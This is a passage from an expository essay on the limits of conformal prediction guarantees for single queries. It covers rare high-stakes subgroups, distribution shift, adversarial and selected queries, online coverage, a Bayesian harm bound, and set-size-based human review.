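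A better bound is possible if the user knows the variance V of coverage across inputs. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided bound on how far a quantity falls below its mean, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs satisfy

coverage at x ≥ 1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

The table compares the two bounds at α = 0.05, using a variance of 0.007, one of the lowest values that Colombo measured.

| Share of inputs | Minimum coverage from the marginal guarantee | Minimum coverage if V = 0.007 |
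|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 95% | 0% | 59% |
| 99% | 0% | 12% |

These figures are averages over calibration sets. For a single calibration set, the bound is lower by a further margin, which Colombo sets to 10 percentage points in the experiments, so the 70% becomes 60%.

The variance is hard to measure. Colombo estimates coverage at an input from the share of hits among its nearest neighbours, which gave a variance of 0.007 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. But a photograph's true label isn't random, so with the calibration set fixed, the method either always covers that photograph or never does. If it covers 95% of photographs, the true variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.048, and the bound for 90% of inputs drops to 30%, which is worse than the bound from marginal coverage alone. An average over eight neighbours, roughly the number Colombo's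 rule gives for this data set, would have a variance of only about 0.006 even if hits and misses were scattered at random. The measured 0.007 therefore probably describes coverage in neighbourhoods, not at individual photographs.

Colombo's theorem allows for estimation error by adding about twice the largest error in estimated coverage to the variance. An error of one percentage point lowers the 70% to 46%. Colombo acknowledges that no finite data set can guarantee a limit on this error without further assumptions.

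Neither bound identifies the inputs with poor coverage, so a user can't tell whether a particular query is one of them.

### One query belongs to many groups

The user could instead look up how well the method does on similar queries. Suppose the query is a medical question in Spanish. Among 10,000 test queries, the method covers 94% of the 2,000 medical questions but only 80% of the 1,000 questions in Spanish, and 100 queries belong to both groups. Both figures apply to this query, but together they don't determine coverage for medical questions in Spanish. The method misses 120 medical questions and 200 Spanish ones, so it could miss all 100 shared queries or none of them.

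Philosophers call this the reference-class problem: the probability of a single event depends on which class of events we assign it to. They usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations have their own versions of it.

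The user could measure coverage on the narrower class of 100 shared queries, but the question may also concern a child, a rare disease and a new drug. If the class must match every such detail, it soon contains only the query itself. A distribution-free guarantee for one rare prompt would require the set to include almost every candidate answer. The level-adaptive method's prompt-dependent probabilities have the same problem, because they are averages over prompts with similar labels.

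*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class is not really a problem, because different prediction methods can be calibrated on different sets and the user can choose one that is guaranteed to be calibrated on the sets of interest. This advice suits an organisation that answers many queries and can name the groups it cares about. It is less helpful to someone with one query, because guarantees for overlapping groups don't extend to their combinations.

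Data can settle some disagreements about coverage over many queries, but not about coverage for a single query. Suppose two models estimate the coverage at each input, and for a tenth of all queries the first model's estimate is more than 10 percentage points higher than the second's. With many queries, that group is large enough to test. The models' average estimates for the group differ by more than 10 points, so at least one is wrong by more than 5, and the share of the group's prediction sets that contain the true answer shows which.

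### A dangerous subject within a 99% guarantee

Suppose 1% of the queries to a medical assistant concern overdoses, and its prediction sets contain the right answer to every query except those. Coverage is exactly 99%, so a 99% guarantee holds, but a user who asks about an overdose always gets a set that lacks the right answer.

The total number of errors would not reveal the problem, because a test on 1500 queries would produce about 15 misses, as expected at 99% coverage. Anyone who sorted the misses by subject would see the pattern, but they would have to think of doing so. A stricter target would help, but even at 99.9% coverage the miss rate for overdose questions could still be 10%, because 0.1% of all queries equals a tenth of the overdose queries.

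Real data can come close to this. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) compares methods on 15 data sets with a rare class. One data set has 58 ordinary cases for every equipment failure. With a gradient-boosted model as the predictor, a single threshold with a 90% target covered less than 1% of those failures. A separate threshold for each class raised average coverage of the rare class across the data sets to 92.2%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes the same risk for skin images, where a method can cover melanoma too rarely and harmless moles too often.

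Correcting low coverage for a rare group requires data from that group. In forecasts for Alzheimer's patients, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that high coverage for the well-predicted majority hid low coverage for high-risk patients. Its corrections restored the target coverage for most of the high-risk groups but failed for the rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients, and for some very rare combinations.

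### Queries from a changed population

The bounds so far assume that the query comes from the same population as the calibration data. If only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting can restore marginal coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, let w(x) be how many times as common input x is in the new population as in the old one. They compute the threshold as in the simplest version of local weighting, but replace the distance-based weights with w(Xᵢ) and w(x).

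The guarantee requires that w be correct up to a constant factor and that the distribution of answers at each input stay the same. In a test on 1503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, a shift in the inputs reduced coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting with the true w raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between data splits because the weights reduce the effective number of calibration examples. A common estimate of that number is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

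Weighting restores only average coverage over the new population. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but about 1% of the new one. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) notes that a shift can change coverage by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations assign to the same event. Here that distance is about 1 percentage point, so an unweighted method with a 95% target still has at least 94% coverage in the new population. Weighting restores the 95% guarantee, but coverage in the subgroup could be zero with or without it.

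The weights in this example are about 21 in the subgroup and 1 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves a better bound for a single calibration set. When α = 0.05, this bound depends on the average weight over the most heavily weighted 5% of the new population. That average is 5.2, so the loss of precision is more like that of a calibration set five times smaller.

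Weighting the inputs does not help if the correct answers change. After an election, people may ask who the prime minister is just as often as before, so the weight stays at 1 even though the correct answer has changed. Correia and Louizos state that no method can guarantee coverage under arbitrary shifts. Their method uses unlabelled data from the new population to learn weights that reduce the loss of coverage, but it does not guarantee that coverage will reach the target.

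Coverage can fall far below the target when the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) calibrated five models of chronic kidney disease with a 90% coverage target. Four of the five reached the target on test patients from the original data set. On a different patient population, all five had coverage below 25%, although there were only two possible labels and a random guess would be right half the time.

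### Queries chosen to cause errors

Someone looking for errors chooses queries where the method fails. If coverage is 90% and they try 50 independent random queries, the chance of finding at least one miss is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If they submit only a query that failed, coverage on submitted queries is close to zero. To protect against any choice of query, a method would need to maintain its coverage at every input, which no useful distribution-free method can guarantee.

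Known methods protect against limited changes to an ordinary query. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines robust coverage as coverage of at least 1 − α even when an attacker can move the input by up to ε. For each candidate answer, these methods compute a lower bound on the score over all inputs within ε of the received input, and include the answer if the bound is at or below the threshold. The original input is one of those inputs, so the robust set contains every answer in the ordinary set for the original input, and the ordinary guarantee still holds. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, adding Lε to the threshold is enough.

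This argument relies on the original query being a random draw from the calibration population, the attacker changing it by no more than ε, and the right answer staying the same. These assumptions are plausible for a photograph with a little added noise but harder to justify for text, where adding the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse the right answer, while a harmless paraphrase may change most of the words.

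Some versions need further assumptions. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) saves computation by adding random noise to each input only once, but an attacker who knows the noise can break its coverage. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attack their own calibration examples. With a suitable attack strength in calibration, coverage stayed within a chosen band over a range of strengths at test time, but the user has to anticipate the kind of attack.

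### Queries selected because of the output

Even an honest user may act only on some outputs, such as prediction sets with a single answer, and these can be wrong much more often than the coverage target suggests. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives an example from a search for HIV drugs in which only 3% of the molecules were active. Every prediction set was either {active} or {active, inactive}, and the obvious rule is to pursue the molecules whose set is {active}. About 80% of those molecules were inactive at a 90% coverage target, and more than 35% were still inactive at a 99% target.

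A prediction set can miss the true label only if the set is {active} and the molecule is inactive. At a 90% target, such errors make up about 10% of all molecules, while correct {active} sets make up at most 3%, so at least 10 in every 13 selected molecules, or 77%, must be inactive.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, aim for a stronger property, coverage of at least 1 − α given that the rule selected the query.

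1. Apply the selection rule. If it selects the new query, continue.
2. Swap the query with each calibration example in turn and apply the rule again. Keep the examples that the rule would select in the query's place.
3. Compute the threshold from the scores of these examples only.

If the rule uses the calibration answers, the swap also requires the query's unknown answer, so the method repeats step 2 for each candidate answer. Given the selection, the query is exchangeable with the remaining examples, and the usual rank argument applies. The method works for any fixed rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration examples, as long as the original data are exchangeable. It can't correct for a user who selects by hunch, because nobody can apply the hunch to the calibration examples.

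The corrected set may also be less useful than the ordinary set that led to the selection. For example, a system might select a patient because the ordinary set contains one diagnosis, but the corrected set might contain three.

Jin and Candès control a different quantity, the expected share of wrong choices on a shortlist. They compute a p-value for each molecule and choose a cutoff with a standard procedure for testing many hypotheses at once. This suits a laboratory that screens thousands of molecules, but with one candidate, the expected share is the probability that the method selects the candidate and is wrong, because an empty shortlist counts as having no errors. If the method selects 5% of such candidates, a 5% limit allows every selection to be wrong. Selection-conditional coverage rules this out, although it is still an average over all the queries that the rule selects.

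### Guarantees over time

If the population keeps changing but the right answer becomes known after each prediction, a method can adjust its threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced an online method of this kind with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability. In the version that Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse, the threshold after query t is

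qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and B, and so does the starting threshold. When the threshold is above B, the set contains every answer, so the next query is a hit and the threshold falls. When it is below 0, the set is empty, so the next query is a miss and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore stays within B + η of its starting value. After T queries, it has changed by η times the number of misses minus αT, so the number of misses differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η. For B = 1 and η = 0.05, this bound is 21 misses. With α = 0.1, the miss rate after 1000 queries is therefore between 7.9% and 12.1%, even if an adversary chose the queries.

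This guarantee is an average over time, so a method that ignores the data could achieve it by outputting the set of all possible answers nine times out of ten and the empty set the tenth time. The update rule can also make a miss on a rare, difficult query more likely, because a run of 100 hits on easy queries lowers the threshold by 0.5.

Gui and colleagues prove that strictly controlling the long-run average worsens a method's performance when the data are in fact independent draws. A method with exactly 90% coverage at every step would have about 1000 misses in 10,000 queries, with a standard deviation of 30. To keep the count closer to 1000 than chance would, a method has to move away from the correct threshold repeatedly. Performance does not worsen, up to a constant factor, if the permitted error in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of queries. With a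 constant step size, the error shrinks as 1/T and coverage at each step keeps fluctuating.

Extensions of these guarantees average over narrower sets of cases, but they need more information or assumptions. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers coverage over time within groups as well as over the whole sequence. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a bound on coverage over short periods if coverage changes smoothly with the method's settings. An AI assistant rarely learns whether its answer was right. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the system sees the right answer only when it declines to predict, and each refusal counts as a miss.

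### Bayesian bounds for one context

A different kind of assumption can give a guarantee for the query itself. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI system that must decide whether an action is safe in a given context. It starts with a list of theories about the world, each of which assigns a probability of harm to every action in every context. A prior gives each theory a weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. Since the true theory is unknown, the paper uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain plausible.

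The main bound ranks the theories by updated weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction c of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If c is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability that any plausible theory gives.

Suppose one of three theories is true, and all three have equal prior weights. The table shows how the data have changed these weights.

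| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

For 90% confidence, c must be below 0.1/3, or 3.3%. With c just below this limit, B stays on the list because it has 9/99 of the combined weight of A and B, but C drops out. The bound on the probability of harm is then 2%. For 98% confidence, c must be below 0.67%, so C stays and the bound rises to 60%. The weighted average of the three probabilities of harm is 0.9%.

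Unlike marginal coverage, this bound holds for all contexts and all times at once, and the data don't have to be independent draws. It therefore still holds when an attacker chooses the context or a user acts only on certain outputs. But the true theory must be on the list with a positive prior weight, and the user needs a lower limit on that weight to choose c, neither of which data can confirm.

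Data alone can't establish that other queries are informative about this one, so a useful bound requires a prior that favours theories in which they are. Suppose the list pairs every theory with an equally weighted one that differs only in predicting certain harm for the present query. If no earlier observation bears on that difference, the two theories in each pair keep equal weights and the bound is 100%, the Bayesian counterpart of an infinitely long prediction interval.

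Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game with ten actions, which ends in an explosion if the reward exceeds a limit. With a small c, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but reward was low. With c close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler safeguard that uses the weighted average probability of harm. The theories in this game could be listed in full. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the weights, find the most cautious plausible theory, correct for approximation errors and limit excessive caution in a real AI system.

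### Prediction sets as a trigger for human review

A common proposal is to let the AI system act when the prediction set is small and to send the query to a person when it is large. This works with any model, including one whose internals are secret, and needs no prior over theories. Set size often tracks difficulty, as in the multiple-choice experiments of Kumar and colleagues. Jessica notes that prediction sets resemble the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors already use, and that the sets suit decisions such as ruling out a critical condition.

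An organisation with many similar queries can also check the whole procedure. Suppose a system with 90% coverage acts alone on 60% of queries. The marginal guarantee allows an error rate of up to 10/60, or 17%, on those queries, because all the errors could fall among them. The organisation can restore 90% coverage on the selected queries by calibrating for them, and can regularly check a random sample to see whether the population has changed. For routine decisions where one error does about as much harm as another, the organisation needs to control the average error rate.

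The case for relying on the guarantee is much weaker for rare, high-stakes queries. Review starts only if the prediction set is large, but a confidently wrong model produces a small one. In the overdose example, every wrong set could contain a single answer, so doctors would review none of them. The guarantee also counts all misses equally, so a method can offset a fatal error with a correct answer to a trivial question.

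Calibrating separately on the dangerous subject would address this, but a 99% target needs at least 99 labelled examples of that subject. If overdoses make up 1% of queries, collecting 99 examples takes about 9,900 randomly chosen queries, each with a reliable right answer. A 99.9% target takes about 100,000.

A simpler safeguard is to send every overdose question to a person, whatever the size of the prediction set, but the system then has to recognise those questions. If it misses 5% of them, the missed questions make up one query in 2000, and a 99% guarantee would still hold even if the system answered them all wrongly.
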